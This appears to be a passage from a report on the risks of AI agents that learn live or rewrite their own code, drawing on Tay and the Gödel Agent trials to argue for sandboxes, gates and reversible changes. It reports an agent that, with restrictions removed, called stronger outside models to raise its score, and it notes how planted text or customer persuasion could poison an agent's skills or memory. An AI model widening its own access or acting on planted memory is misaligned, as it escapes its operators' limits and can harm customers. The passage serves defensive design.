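Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, is the best-known failure of a system meant to learn from the public. Users soon got it to post abusive messages. Microsoft introduced Tay on a Wednesday and apologized for its "offensive and hurtful tweets" that Friday (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Users had asked Tay to repeat some of the messages, so the case isn't a clean test of live learning. It does show how quickly strangers can exploit a system that draws on what they write.

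According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft took Tay offline but accidentally released it again on March 30 during testing, and the bot resumed posting. A test system with no access to the public account couldn't have posted to it.

Gödel Agent gives a better measure of how often self-modification goes wrong. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, let an agent rewrite its own code in the memory of the running program, including the code that decides on the next rewrite. They ran 100 trials on mathematics problems in several languages:

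- in 92%, performance dropped temporarily at some point
- in 4%, the program ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had damaged the code it used to improve itself
- in 14%, the agent finished worse than it began.

The optimized agent still solved 64.2% of the test problems, compared with 28.0% for the simple method it started from. It often recovered from a bad change by trying something else or going back to an earlier version. An operator running the process offline could ignore the drops in performance and keep the best result, but in live service customers would experience every drop.

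These trials used GPT-3.5, so the percentages don't apply to current models. But GPT-5.6 Luna also finished below its starting point when it could rewrite its whole harness, so the danger remains. Yin and colleagues recommend making such modifications in a sandbox and limiting their scope.

### When live learning is worth the risk

Whether an agent should learn live depends first on whether people can undo its mistakes. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion from Tab, but a refund that has reached a customer's account is much harder to get back. A live agent can safely try a new wording for an apology, but not a new rule for deciding who gets paid.

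Feedback also has to arrive before the mistake spreads. Suppose the refund agent loads a new skill in 1% of its 100,000 daily conversations. It will use the skill 20 times in about half an hour, and if each result is known at once, a rule like SkillForge's can then remove the skill. If errors are found only in a monthly audit, the agent will have used the skill about 30,000 times. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer because users will judge the finished work.

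A lesson the agent applies to only one customer carries less risk than one it applies to all. If the agent wrongly remembers that a customer prefers Portuguese, only that customer is affected. An error in a shared skill can affect every customer, and so can any text a stranger plants in it. Private memory still carries some risk, because a customer could persuade the agent to remember a special right to refunds. The agent should store preferences in private memory and look up entitlements in the company's records.

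No live lesson should be able to widen the agent's permissions. When Yin and colleagues removed the restrictions on Gödel Agent, it began calling stronger models such as GPT-4o, and its mathematics score rose to 90.6%. That was a sensible way to score higher, but a refund agent that did the same could send customers' details to an outside company. New tools, accounts, data sources and spending limits should go through the gate and staged release even when the lesson that requires them looks harmless.

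The two halves of PILOT can therefore follow different rules. A supervisor can correct the refund agent during a conversation, within its existing permissions, so the customer benefits immediately. The skill that the supervisor writes afterward can stay in the improvement environment as a candidate for promotion.
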